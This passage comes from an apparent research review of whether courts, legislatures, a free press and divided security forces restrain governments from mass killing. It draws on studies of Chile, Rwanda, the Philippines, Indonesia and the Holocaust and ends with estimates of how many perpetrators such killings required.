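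Hill and Jones tested each model on data held back from fitting, which penalises models that fit chance patterns. They also used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and makes fewer assumptions about how the factors are related. Few factors improved the predictions much. According to Chae's account of the study, the largest gain came from knowing whether a country was in a civil war. Democratic institutions predicted some kinds of repression far better than others, and Hill and Jones attribute this to the same overlap in definitions that weakens the case for party competition.

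Some features of a country's legal system predicted repression unexpectedly well, and Hill and Jones recommend that researchers pay them more attention. Courts might succeed where legislatures fail because a judge can order the police to produce a particular prisoner, while a legislature mostly votes on laws and budgets. Courts can therefore interfere with arrests and disappearances that legislators never vote on. But Hill and Jones were predicting repression in general, most of which falls far short of mass killing. Independent judges may also simply be most common under governments that already accept being overruled.

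### Which comes first, the institutions or the restraint?

That doubt applies to all of this literature. If constrained rulers kill less, the constraints may be stopping them. But rulers with no wish to kill may also be more likely to leave courts and parliaments alone, or a third factor, such as strong opposition parties or a wealthy middle class, may produce both independent institutions and cautious rulers.

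Harff's model missed the killings in Chile and the Philippines because it used conditions from before democracy collapsed there, and Henisz's index could mislead in the same way. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, the average score fell from 0.80 to 0 in Chile and from 0.41 to 0 in the Philippines. Henisz records each country's institutions as they stood on 1 January, so Chile still counted as constrained in 1973, the year of the coup. Using the 1973 score would make Chile look like a failure of veto players, while using the 1974 score would make it look like evidence that they restrain rulers. Both readings would be wrong, because the people who carried out the killings had closed the Chilean congress, so it had no chance to vote on them.

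Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measured institutions five years before the abuses, which makes it less likely that a ruler dismantled the institutions to prepare for a particular crackdown. But a slow-moving cause, such as a strong opposition, could still shape both the institutions and the later abuses. The interaction between armies and institutions doesn't prove that institutions restrain rulers either, because a ruler with no wish to kill wouldn't use a large army for it, whether or not a legislature was watching.

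Dictatorships offer a somewhat better test, because some have legislatures without free elections. Chae cites Rivera, who found that dictatorships with legislatures used less violence against their people, and Davenport, who found the same of single-party regimes. This favours veto players over elections. But the electoral autocracies in Butcher and colleagues' data also had legislatures, and they were more likely than closed autocracies to begin killing at least 1,000 people. A dictator may also set up a legislature because he has already decided to buy off his opponents, in which case the legislature is a result of the milder policy rather than its cause.

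The most convincing evidence would be cases in which a ruler wanted a massacre and a court or legislature prevented it. Lists of mass killings can't include these cases, because nobody died. The available evidence makes it reasonable to believe that effective constraints lower the risk, but it gives little idea of how much, or of whether adding a court or a second chamber to an otherwise unchanged autocracy would save anyone.

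It is also uncertain how long such institutions would survive a determined ruler. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis 2021) uses the veto-player approach to measure how hard it is to amend the constitutions of 94 democracies. Strict amendment rules can slow a leader who tries to remove checks legally, but they don't stop one who, like Pinochet, has the army's support for ignoring the constitution.

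A ruler may not need to remove the veto players if he can carry out the killing without involving them. Sri Lanka's death squads, for example, did not need a new law. Chae quotes a 2009 warning from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that governments were increasingly handing such work to loosely affiliated armed groups, and pro-government militias were present in 86% of the observations in his own data. Ministers can deny responsibility for what a militia does. A legislature can cut off its money and a court can try its members, but only after someone has found out who is paying it.

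## Does a free press save lives?

Finding out who pays a militia is often a job for journalists. In theory, a free press restrains a ruler because reporters expose an abuse, the public hears about it and reacts, and voters, legislators or a court punish the people responsible. A ruler who expects this may decide not to order a massacre.

The press can fail to expose wrongdoing even without a censor, because investigations are expensive and journalists who offend officials lose their sources. *Fourth Estate or Mouthpiece?* (Whitten-Woodring and James 2012) therefore defines the independence of a country's media as G × C, where G is freedom from government control and C is freedom from commercial pressure, each between 0 and 1. A country with a G of 0.9 and a C of 0.2 would score only 0.18, while a country with a G of 0.5 and a C of 0.6 would score 0.30, even though its media are much less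 free from the government. Whitten-Woodring and James say that, on this definition, the American media could be less independent than Sri Lanka's.

Whitten-Woodring and James cite Michael Chwe, who found that people deciding whether to revolt need to know what others know. Someone who hears a rumour of a massacre may stay at home, but someone who reads about it on a front page knows that their neighbours have probably read it too.

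News coverage may make matters worse if nobody can punish the ruler. It helps people organise protests, and a ruler who can't lose office in an election may respond with more violence. Researchers disagree about which institutions are best at punishing rulers. Christian Davenport found that elections and participation reduced repression more than checks by other authorities did, while Gates and Aydin found nearly the opposite for mass killing.

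### Free media under autocrats

Jenifer Whitten-Woodring had already tested part of this argument in *Watchdog or Lapdog?* (2009), using data on 93 countries from 1981 to 1995. She compared media freedom with governments' records on political imprisonment, torture, murder and disappearance. Free media were associated with better treatment of citizens only in the most democratic countries, and with worse treatment in the most autocratic ones.

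Better reporting could explain part of the second result. Researchers usually score abuses from reports by human rights groups and foreign governments, which rely partly on local journalists, so an autocracy with a free press may look worse than an equally brutal one without one. The same bias would make democracies with a free press look worse too, so it can't explain why they did better.

Autocrats who allow a free press may also differ from those who don't. Whitten-Woodring and James suggest that some allow it to look legitimate, while others use it to learn what their officials are doing in remote regions. A ruler who distrusts his own officials might be more violent for reasons unrelated to the press.

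Whitten-Woodring's examples were Mexico and Uganda. As Mexican reporters became more persistent, their work became more dangerous, according to The Wilson Quarterly. But years of coverage of government scandals helped discredit the ruling party, which lost the presidency in 2000 after holding it for more than 70 years. Ugandan reporters exposed massive human rights violations, but President Yoweri Museveni, in office since 1986, stayed in power. He sought a seventh term in January 2026. *A Gathering Impunity* (Obadare, 2026) describes a well-timed internet blackout and an assault on independent media during that campaign.

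Mexico eventually completed the process by holding an election that the ruling party could lose, but this took years. The Rwandan genocide was over in about 100 days, so a press that slowly discredits a government may do little for people whom that government is already killing.

### Separating the press from democracy

*Media Freedom, Democracy, and Security* (Nord, Lundstedt and Lindberg, 2024) is the broadest review of this research, written by V-Dem researchers for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They call media freedom "a necessary but not a sufficient condition" for reducing state repression. In their data, media freedom correlates at about 0.8 with freedom from political killings and torture by the government (1 would be a perfect match).

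That correlation doesn't show that media freedom is necessary to restrain governments. Nord and colleagues point out that some autocracies have little media freedom and relatively little repression. Those countries may be hiding their abuses, but if the scores are right, a government can refrain from killing people even where the press isn't free.

A bigger problem is that media freedom has a correlation of 0.9 with democracy, partly by definition, since V-Dem's index of electoral democracy includes a measure of free expression and alternative sources of information. Researchers can still try to separate the two with a regression, but only 19% of the variation in media freedom is independent of democracy (1 − 0.9²). Other things being equal, this makes the margin of error for the effect of media freedom about 2.3 times as wide as it would be if the two were unrelated. Making up for that would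 take about five times as many observations, and there are too few countries to provide them.

Ideally, researchers would compare democracies that have free media with democracies that don't, but in V-Dem's 2023 data no democracy scored below 0.64 out of 1 for media freedom. Autocracies ranged from about 0 to 0.8, so most of the useful comparisons are among them. Whitten-Woodring found that free media could do harm in autocracies.

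Nord and colleagues also found that a little media freedom may carry a higher risk of civil conflict than none. The estimated risk that a conflict would begin rose until media freedom reached 0.42, and then fell. Their explanation draws on research on partial democracies, which holds that these states are open enough for rebels to organise but too repressive for peaceful opposition to work. Civil war is a strong risk factor for mass killing, so a government that loosens censorship without changing anything else could also make mass killing more likely.

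### Evidence on mass killing itself

Very little of this research is about mass killing. Whitten-Woodring and the V-Dem researchers measured abuses such as torture and political murder, which are far more common. A newspaper that can shame a police chief over a death in custody may still have no influence on a government that thinks it is fighting for survival.

*The Strategic Versus the Neo-Ideological Model*, a master's thesis by Palcu-Johnston (2023), comes closer. It covers 158 countries from 1955 to 2011 and uses Butcher and colleagues' data, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths. Media freedom was only a control variable, rated as free, imperfectly free or not free. Each step away from free media was associated with roughly double the odds that a mass killing would begin the next year (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.3). The result was barely statistically significant, and it narrowly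 missed significance in a version of the model designed for rare events.

The same regression included a country's Polity score, a measure of democracy, which had no detectable association with mass killing. But press freedom and democracy are so closely related that a regression can easily misattribute the effect of one to the other, so this result doesn't show that the press matters and democracy doesn't.

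Palcu-Johnston compared media freedom with killings that began in the same year and found an odds ratio of about 1, which means no association. This is odd because governments that silence the press as they start killing should make the same-year association stronger. The margin of error was again wide, from about 0.4 to 2.3, so the two results may not conflict, and both are too imprecise to settle the question.

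The Early Warning Project includes government censorship among the 38 variables in its forecasts, but not in its list of factors that raise the risk, such as a large population, recent coup attempts and a history of mass killing. This omission is only weak evidence that censorship has no effect, because the list is incomplete and the project's statistical method shrinks the estimates for variables that overlap.

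Studies have tested the effect of publicity from abroad more directly. *J'Accuse!* (Krain, 2012) examined genocides and politicides under way between 1976 and 2008. Criticism by Amnesty International, the media of rich northern countries and the UN's human rights commission was associated with less severe killing afterwards. Another analysis, summarised in Peace Science Digest, found a small benefit, and only in politicides. A single Amnesty report raised the estimated chance that the killing would become less severe from 63% to 66.5%.

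These studies test whether publicity, much of it from outside the country, reduces killing that has already begun, so they can't show whether a free domestic press would have prevented the killing. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* reviewed 23 reports on such publicity. Their findings were mixed, and only two of them dealt with mass atrocities.

Two cases from an earlier version of the museum's review show how hard it is to isolate the effect of exposure. In September 2009, Guinea's security forces killed more than 150 people at a protest in a stadium. Foreign governments condemned the military ruler, Moussa Dadis Camara, and imposed sanctions, but he left the country only after a would-be assassin wounded him. In 2004, American officials publicly accused Sudan's government of genocide in Darfur, but President Omar al-Bashir stayed in power until 2019.

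### Famine and newspapers

The best-known claim that a free press saves lives is about famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. A government that has to face voters and newspapers has strong reason not to ignore starvation. A free press also gives the government information it may lack. During the Chinese famine of 1958–61, Sen writes, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did, because local officials had exaggerated their harvests and no newspaper could contradict them.

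Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, tested the argument within one democracy. They compared how much food and disaster relief 16 Indian state governments provided between 1958 and 1992 when harvests failed or floods damaged crops. Because all the states had the same constitution and national press laws, this comparison avoids much of the difficulty of comparing India with China.

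States where more people bought newspapers increased food relief more when food production fell. When production fell by 10%, public food distribution rose by about 1% in a state with median newspaper circulation and by about 2.3% in a state at the 75th percentile. Papers in regional languages accounted for most of the difference, which makes sense if they cover local crises and local voters read them. Besley and Burgess measured relief but did not count the lives it saved.

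This is good evidence that the three steps can work when voters want the government to act. Feeding hungry people is popular almost everywhere, but in a mass killing the government intends the deaths, and many voters may approve of them if the victims are a hated minority. Sen's argument therefore applies best to deaths that a government causes by neglect or ignorance, including some that Rummel counts as democide but Harff does not.

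### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Media can also encourage killing. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a private Rwandan station with close ties to the ruling elite, called the Tutsi minority "cockroaches" and urged Hutu civilians to help kill them.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated the station's effect on participation in the genocide. Hills block radio signals, so two villages at the same distance from a transmitter could have very different reception. If the hills between a village and the transmitter had no other influence on violence there, comparing such villages would reveal the effect of the broadcasts. To measure participation, Yanagizawa-Drott counted the people in each village whom local courts later prosecuted for taking part.

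Villages with better reception had more perpetrators. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to the station. The broadcasts also seem to have spread violence to villages that couldn't hear them, as militias there joined in after their neighbours did. For militia violence, this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

The estimate is open to dispute because it assumes that people with good reception were listening, and what is known about Rwandans' radio habits casts doubt on that. Adding reception to the model also doesn't improve its predictions for villages that weren't used to fit it, though this test can miss an effect that is small compared with other influences on the violence. Even if the estimate is right, about 90% of participation had other causes. FIRE, an American free-speech group, points to the civil war, earlier massacres and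 decades of official rhetoric that treated Tutsi as outsiders.

RTLM helped the people in power to kill, so it was not acting as a watchdog. But it shows a weakness in Whitten-Woodring and James's formula, which scores media higher for being partisan instead of commercial. A hate station could get that higher score as easily as a newspaper that investigates torture. *When the Fourth Estate Becomes a Fifth Column* (2016) compares many countries and reports more civil conflict in those with both free media and high social intolerance. When much of the audience already hates a minority, a free press may spread that hatred.

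### Killings of journalists

Journalists who scrutinize governments also risk being killed for it. In *Understanding journalist killings*, Carey and Gohdes (2020) collected data on journalists killed worldwide between 2002 and 2016, excluding deaths in crossfire and other incidents not aimed at journalists. They found that state agents murdered more journalists in democracies than in autocracies. Most of the victims in democracies worked for local or regional outlets, and few died in capital cities.

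Their explanation is that a corrupt mayor in a democracy can't close a newspaper the way an autocrat can. If the mayor has to win elections, he could lose his job over a damaging story, and murder may be the easiest way to stop it. Among democracies, moving from no elected local government to a fully elected one raised the yearly probability that state agents would kill at least one journalist by about two percentage points. Moving from clean to highly corrupt courts raised it by about five points. Nearly 90% of journalists' killers around the world escape punishment.

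*Are most journalists killed in democracies?* (Boese-Schlosser, 2024) examined the same years and found that most of the murders happened in countries in the middle of the range between autocracy and democracy, and that journalists were safe only in liberal democracies. Its findings differ from Carey and Gohdes's largely because the two studies define democracy differently. Many countries in that middle range hold competitive elections, so Carey and Gohdes count them as democracies.

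A low number of murders of journalists can mean that journalists are safe, or that the government has already stopped anyone from publishing the kind of work that gets journalists killed. A rise in the number is more informative in a country that has had little repression, because human rights conditions in such countries tend to get worse in the two years after a journalist is killed.

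## Does dividing the armed forces restrain a ruler?

A ruler who has silenced the press and ignored the courts still needs armed people to carry out a massacre. Many dictators divide those people among several organisations, because an army strong enough to protect a ruler could also overthrow him.

Counterbalancing means setting armed organisations against each other so that none of them can stage a coup. A president might keep a guard unit, a militarised police force and a party militia outside the army's chain of command, so that a general who marched on the palace would have to fight all three. Counterbalancing is one form of coup-proofing, which *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) describes as leaders' strategies to stop any group inside or outside the state from seizing power. The political scientist Erica De Bruin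 finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*.

Rulers divide their forces to protect themselves, but the division might protect civilians too. If a massacre needs the help of every force, any commander can block it by refusing. If it needs only one, every extra force gives the ruler another chance of finding a willing commander. For example, if there are three forces and each commander has a 50% chance of agreeing, whatever the others do, the chance that all three agree is 12.5%, while the chance that at least one agrees is 87.5%.

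| Number of forces | Chance of a massacre if all must agree | Chance of a massacre if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% |

Real commanders also watch each other. A commander who fears losing money or rank to a rival force may kill to prove his loyalty, which would raise the chances in both columns.

### Fewer genocides in failing states

Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago (2016), in *The Differentiation of Security Forces and the Onset of Genocidal Violence*, tested the more hopeful prediction on years of state failure between 1971 and 2003. They expected a larger number of independent military and paramilitary organisations to act as a restraint, and found that genocidal violence was less likely to begin where the forces were more divided. Including the structure of the forces also improved forecasts of genocide, and Hill and Jones preferred forecasting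 to statistical significance as a test.

Genocides are so rare that the result may depend on a few countries. Like Harff's odds ratio for autocracy, it also covers only states that are already failing, so if rival armed forces make civil war or collapse more likely, some of the benefit disappears.

### More violence from fragmented secret police

Sheena Greitens reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about dictatorships in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016). She argues that a dictator has to choose between organising his security forces to prevent a coup and organising them to prevent a popular uprising. Preventing a coup requires fragmented forces, in which several organisations have overlapping jobs and none has authority to coordinate the rest. The forces must also be exclusive, recruiting from a narrow group such as the ruler's tribe, region or class. Preventing an uprising requires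 a single coordinated organisation with members and informants throughout society.

Her dissertation, *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (2013), gives separate reasons why fragmentation and exclusivity should each lead to more violence.

| | Effect on intelligence | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Agencies don't share what they know, so nobody can analyse it properly | Agencies compete to catch the most "enemies of the state" |
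| Exclusivity | Agents know little about the communities they watch | Agents find it easier to hurt people who aren't their friends, neighbours or relatives |

Police who know who is planning a protest can arrest the leaders the night before, but without that intelligence they may arrest and torture everyone they suspect. After Chile's 1973 coup, the security services communicated so badly that nobody collected information on the people they had executed or made to disappear. Greitens's example of competition comes from a democracy, where the Los Angeles Times discovered in 2007 that the Los Angeles County sheriff's department was running contests to see which station could arrest the most people in 24 hours.

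Her main evidence comes from three anti-communist dictatorships in Asia. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's forces killed thousands of people in the early years of the "White Terror". A National Security Bureau had authority over the security agencies after 1955, and the state executed almost nobody in the last two decades of authoritarian rule. The Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos had at least five security organisations and no coordinator, and violence rose steadily while he was in power. South Korea reorganised its agencies more than once, and its violence rose and fell. Taiwan's forces also reached further into society, with one member of the internal security forces for every 132 people, compared with one for every 1,120 in the Philippines in the 1980s.

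The Philippines is the most useful of these cases because the regime's age can't explain why violence rose under Marcos. Violence often falls as a dictatorship ages, because the government has already killed, jailed or exiled its most dangerous opponents. That could explain the decline in Taiwan whether or not the new bureau made any difference. It could also explain the decline in Chile, where the security services had a coordinator from 1977. But Marcos's forces were both fragmented and exclusive, so the Philippine case doesn't show which of the two caused the increase.

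The two features usually occur together, as the political scientist Joseph Wright points out in a discussion of Greitens's book (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26*). Separating their effects would take data on many countries, which Greitens acknowledges don't yet exist. North Korea suggests that broad recruitment isn't enough to limit abuse. It has one security agent or informant for every 40 people, the densest network in Greitens's figures, and she says its human rights abuses are among the world's worst.

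Wright also objects that Greitens interprets similar facts differently in different countries. Greitens treats Marcos's creation of several security organisations as fragmentation, but treats seven intelligence agencies reporting on one South Korean university campus as a sign of inclusivity. Greitens replies that the Korean agencies all answered to the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, while nobody coordinated the Philippine ones. The distinction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing who really gave the orders. Coordination can also change within a single government. The South Korean president at the time was Park Chung-hee, whose regime is listed in Greitens's own table as having no coordinating authority.

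Greitens's choice of countries limits her theory in another way. Wright notes that, apart from Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the dictatorships Greitens studied ended peacefully and became fairly stable democracies, which is true of only about a quarter of dictatorships since 1946. Greitens chose them partly because democracies open the old regimes' archives. Jasen Castillo, another reviewer, adds that Hitler and Stalin guarded against both coups and popular revolts. Two of the deadliest dictatorships in history therefore don't fit neatly into either of her types.

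### Killing to win a struggle inside the regime

Van der Maat (2020) argues in *Genocidal Consolidation* that rivalry within a regime may be a reason for mass killing as well as an obstacle to it. He lists 31 campaigns since 1945 that killed at least 10,000 civilians a year. In 19 of them, governments fighting guerrillas killed people in rebel areas, apparently to deprive the rebels of support. The other 12 took place where there were no guerrillas or far from where they operated. They include the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution in China, the killings in Indonesia in 1965, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and the Rwandan genocide.

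These 12 are puzzling because leaders often began them when their position was weakest. Mass killing provokes armed resistance and can bring foreign intervention, so a leader who only wanted to destroy a group would do better to defeat his rivals first. Van der Maat suggests that the killing is a way of defeating them. The leader arms a militia that his rivals don't control and sends it against an outside group. Local officials must either help or resist, and their choice shows whose side they are on. Because the militia isn't attacking the rivals directly, the rivals' supporters can save themselves by going along with the killing. Once his rivals have lost that support, the leader can remove them.

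He measured rivalry by coups, attempted coups, and rumours or allegations of coups. Nondemocratic countries had at least one of these in 292 country-years, and mass killing outside guerrilla areas followed six times (2.1%). It also began six times in the other 2,272 country-years (0.3%). Such killing was therefore about 7.8 times as likely after signs of rivalry, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 24. Killing in guerrilla areas was not significantly associated with rivalry after he controlled for other factors.

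He also recorded purges of senior figures who had armed followers of their own, such as generals and secret police chiefs.

| Years compared | Years with a purge of an armed rival |
|---|---|
| Mass killing away from guerrillas | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Other years under the same leaders | 3 of 87 (3%) |
| Mass killing in guerrilla areas | 12 of 105 (11%) |
| Years at high risk of mass killing, but without it | 59 of 254 (23%) |

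The second row makes it unlikely that these leaders were simply unusually prone to purging. A crisis could still have caused both the purges and the killing. The measure of rivalry also has a weakness, because a ruler can invent a coup plot to justify what he already intends to do. Indonesia is counted among the cases that followed a coup attempt, but Ahram (2014), in *The Role of State-Sponsored Militias in Genocide*, says it remains unclear whether the events that set off the killing were a botched coup or a pretext. Only six of the mass killings followed signs of rivalry, so even one doubtful case matters.

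Rwanda shows both how divided forces might stop a massacre and why they can fail. In April 1994, assassins killed President Juvénal Habyarimana and the army's chief of staff. Hutu hardliners controlled the Presidential Guard, while reformist Hutu officers took charge of a deeply divided army. The two forces fought in and around the capital for three days, at times with artillery, as the hardliners began to kill civilians. Even this split between rival commanders did not prevent the genocide.

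But the hardliners didn't need the army because they had the Interahamwe, a militia that recruited the poor with offers of loot and status. Van der Maat writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Autocrats Kill* that these militias were useless against the well-trained Tutsi rebels but effective at taking over the administration of villages and towns. Where the reformists were strongest, local officials rallied people to resist, but as neighbouring districts fell to the hardliners, the militias there became free to attack the districts still holding out. Within two weeks, the hardliners had purged General Marcel Gatsinzi and the rest of the reformist command and taken control of the whole Hutu state.

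*Predicting violence within genocide*, which compares Rwanda's 145 communes, supports part of this account. Killing began earlier where extremists had strong control and few competitors, and later where Hutu and Tutsi were more integrated, because breaking the ties between them took time. Rivalry among national leaders may have given the hardliners a motive for genocide, even though rivalry within a commune delayed the killing there.

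The political scientist Scott Straus explains the genocide differently, as a desperate attempt by the Hutu leadership to win the war with the Tutsi rebels. Van der Maat objects that this doesn't explain indiscriminate killing in areas the government firmly controlled, where it could have picked out actual opponents. But the war could explain those killings if the leaders believed that every Tutsi was a potential rebel. Both motives were present in 1994, and we can't tell from Rwanda alone which mattered more.

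### Militias as a way round the army

Most governments have never had complete control over armed force in their territory. Ahram (2016), in *Pro Government Militias and the Repertoires of Illicit State Violence*, calls states "oligopolists of violence", meaning that they share the use of force with party leaders, local strongmen and tribal leaders. If a government can hand the killing to one of these groups, a reluctant army can no longer prevent it by refusing to take part.

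In March 1991, Serbia's Slobodan Milošević ordered the Yugoslav army to put down protests against him. Van der Maat reports that it refused, which gave Milošević reason to look for another group. The authorities secretly armed hooligans to create militias. The mass killing in Yugoslavia that began that year is one of van der Maat's 12 cases.

Some governments use militias because their soldiers are reluctant to kill, but Ahram also links militias to weak states, which lack the police and officials to kill on a large scale by themselves. In Indonesia in 1965–66, army officers oversaw most of the killing of suspected communists but left much of it to Islamic youth groups armed with scythes and swords. The killing looked most like mob violence in the countryside, where the army's control was weakest. By contrast, the military governments of Argentina and Chile in the 1970s had strong bureaucracies,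 which they used to abduct and execute suspected leftists.

Militias were active in all 12 of the killings away from guerrillas in van der Maat's data. This isn't strong evidence that such killings depend on militias, because militias are common in wartime. If they were present as often in van der Maat's countries as in Chae's data (86%), all 12 cases would have them by chance about one time in six (0.86 to the power of 12 is 0.16). Nine of the 12 killings also began before 1981, the first year covered by the militia data that Sabine Carey, Neil Mitchell and Will Lowe collected. For those earlier years, van der Maat looked for militias only in cases of mass violence, so we can't compare these cases with peaceful years.

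A government that relies on militias also gives up some control over who is killed. Indonesians used the campaign to settle local scores, and the victims included labour organisers, Chinese merchants and peasants who had gained from land reform. But the army kept some control. The violence subsided once President Sukarno had given up power to General Suharto, and the army then restrained the Islamic groups that wanted to continue.

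Ahram thinks local armed groups can also protect people, and that outsiders trying to prevent genocide might do better to strengthen them than to build up a central army. Officials in Rwanda's reformist communes did organise resistance, which gives this idea some support, but no commune could hold out for long once the hardliners controlled its neighbours.

### Do the studies contradict each other?

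Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Pilster and colleagues looked at how many armed organisations a country had, while Greitens looked at whether anyone coordinated them and whom they recruited. South Korea's seven intelligence agencies would look divided by a simple count, but Greitens considers them coordinated. Van der Maat measured struggles among leaders, which can break out inside a single army.

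Greitens and Van der Maat also study different outcomes. Greitens wants to explain how much violence a dictatorship uses and how carefully it chooses its victims, including in ordinary repression. Argentina's military government killed about 1,280 people a year, compared with 18 a year in Brazil, and she treats this as a large difference. Van der Maat leaves Argentina out because it falls far below his threshold. Of her three main countries, only the Philippines is on his list, for killings in guerrilla areas that began in 1973.

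Divided forces could therefore make everyday repression bloodier while making genocide less likely to begin. They could also make a genocide deadlier once it had started. *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* modeled the onset and severity of genocide separately, and doing the same would help in studying the effects of divided forces.

Even so, the finding of Pilster and colleagues may partly reflect when rulers choose to divide their forces, so it doesn't establish that commanders refused to take part in massacres. Wright cites research by Jun Koga Sudduth, who found that rulers divide their forces when the risk of a coup is low, because reorganising the army angers the officers who could overthrow them. If so, divided forces may be a sign of a secure ruler. Van der Maat's theory predicts that secure rulers have less reason to kill, so the finding may overstate how much dividing the forces restrains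 them. If rulers instead divide their forces when they fear a coup, the finding may understate the restraint.

Counterbalancing could also save lives by stopping coups, one of the strongest triggers of mass killing that Chesler and Verdeja identified. This would work even if every force would have obeyed an order to shoot civilians. Divided forces would then help prevent the killing that can follow a seizure of power, but would offer little protection against a ruler who is already in office and has one force willing to kill for him.

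## How many people has mass killing required, and how often did they refuse?

Mass killing may not require many willing killers. In his doctoral thesis, *Final solutions*, Valentino (2001) argued that a small group of political or military leaders usually decides on mass killing and often carries it out without active support from the rest of society. He studied eight cases, including the Holocaust, Rwanda and Stalin's Soviet Union, and concluded that neighbours rarely turn on each other. If he is right, leaders need some armed men and a passive public, and they have little reason to fear that people will refuse to help.

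In a review of the book, Gregory Stanton objects that five of the eight cases are politicides, a selection that favours an explanation based on leaders' political aims. That criticism is mainly about why leaders kill, rather than how much help they need. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) argues that mass killing generally requires the support or acquiescence of large sections of society for months or years, though he acknowledges that scholars disagree about how much support is necessary.

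Part of the disagreement is about what counts as help. Some people have to do the killing, and others have to organise it by drawing up lists, running trains and passing on orders. Everyone else has to let it happen rather than hide victims or protest. Some people in each of these roles refused. Refusing to kill usually saved few lives, because leaders could find other killers. Refusal by officials and obstruction by neighbours were less common, but sometimes saved thousands.

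### Counting the killers

Estimates of the number of perpetrators in Rwanda once ranged from tens of thousands to three million, which would have been every Hutu adult. For *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, Straus (2004) interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed and been sentenced, and asked how many people had taken part in their attack. The average was 22 from each cellule, the smallest unit of local government. Killing took place in about 5,850 cellules, which gives roughly 129,000 people. After adding soldiers and militiamen, and allowing for different people joining different attacks, Straus estimated that there were 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14% to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. He put the number of deaths at 500,000 or more, an average of between two and three per perpetrator.

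Much of the adjustment was informed guesswork, but court records give a similar number. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) matched records from about 1.6 million trials and found that the courts had convicted between 229,000 and 234,000 people of violent offences. Other researchers have estimated that more than 400,000 people took part in the violence.

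Some perpetrators killed far more people than others. Straus's prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. He calculated that if there were 200,000 perpetrators and 180,000 of them killed at that rate, they would have killed 126,000 people. That leaves about 374,000 of the 500,000 deaths, or three-quarters, to the other 20,000. But prisoners have good reason to understate what they did. If the true average for the 180,000 was 1.4, the other 20,000 would be responsible for only half the deaths.

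A better-known figure comes from *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide* (Rogall 2015), which attributes at least 83% of the killing to 10% of the perpetrators. Rogall estimated how many villagers joined in because soldiers and militiamen had come from outside, so the figure does not mean that 10% of the perpetrators killed 83% of the victims with their own hands. A simple comparison of villages could overstate or understate the outsiders' effect, because armed groups might have gone where people were already eager to kill or where they needed the most persuading. To avoid this problem, Rogall used the rain that had made some villages hard to reach.

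Each additional militiaman led about 7.3 more civilians to take part. Without the 50,000 militiamen from outside and the roughly 365,000 villagers they led to take part, there would have been about 415,000 fewer perpetrators, or 83% of the roughly 500,000 total. This estimate assumes that an effect measured by comparing villages would still hold if no militiamen had gone to any village.

The militias were too few to do the killing alone, according to the American Economic Association's *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021), which summarizes the published version of Rogall's study. If the villagers had resisted, they would probably have overwhelmed the militias. Rogall's results therefore support Valentino's view that a small group sets off the killing, but not the view that a small group is enough to finish it.

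The Einsatzgruppen, mobile squads that followed the German army into the Soviet Union in 1941, had about 3,000 men but relied on many others, so they are weaker evidence than they first appear that a few killers are enough. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum says they murdered well over a million civilians, working with local collaborators and army units. That would be hundreds of deaths per man if the squads had acted alone, and Holocaust deniers use their small size to argue that the killings were impossible. Holocaust Denial on Trial's *Einsatzgruppen* rebuts this by explaining that the squads could call on another 36,000 police and SS men. The army also supplied trucks, and its soldiers sometimes took part in the shooting.

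Even these figures omit the squads' local helpers. In eastern Galicia, about 2,000 Germans and 4,000 Ukrainians took part in exterminating the Jews, according to the historian Thomas Sandkühler (cited in the blog Holocaust Controversies, 2008).

A professional secret police, the NKVD, carried out Stalin's Great Terror of 1937–38. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* puts the number of people shot at 681,000, while The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* puts it at about 800,000. A directory compiled for the human rights society Memorial lists 39,950 officers who received state security ranks between 1935 and early 1941, according to Interfax's *Memorial publishes on its site list of almost 40,000 NKVD officials* (2016). The lower death toll works out to about 17 deaths per listed officer. The directory includes men who joined after the Terror or never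 attended an execution, but it omits many helpers without such ranks, including ordinary police.

| Case | Deaths | People counted | Deaths per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 (Straus) | 500,000 | 175,000–210,000 | 2.4–2.9 |
| Einsatzgruppen alone | 1.15 million | 3,000 | about 380 |
| Einsatzgruppen with other German police and SS units | 1.15 million | 39,000 | about 29 |
| Soviet executions, 1937–38 | 681,000 | 39,950 | 17 |

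These ratios can mislead when they leave out most of the people involved, as the second row does. The other rows differ partly because the killers used different weapons. In Rwanda, machetes accounted for about 38% of the deaths and firearms for about 15%, according to a government study that Straus cites but could not verify. The Germans and Soviets mostly used guns.

Gas further reduced the number of killers needed. At Treblinka, a death camp in occupied Poland, roughly 30 German staff and 100 guards murdered about 900,000 people, an average of about 7,000 each. But the camp still depended on a large organisation to identify the victims, round them up and put them on trains, and the camp staff forced Jewish prisoners to do much of the work inside.

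### Refusing to kill

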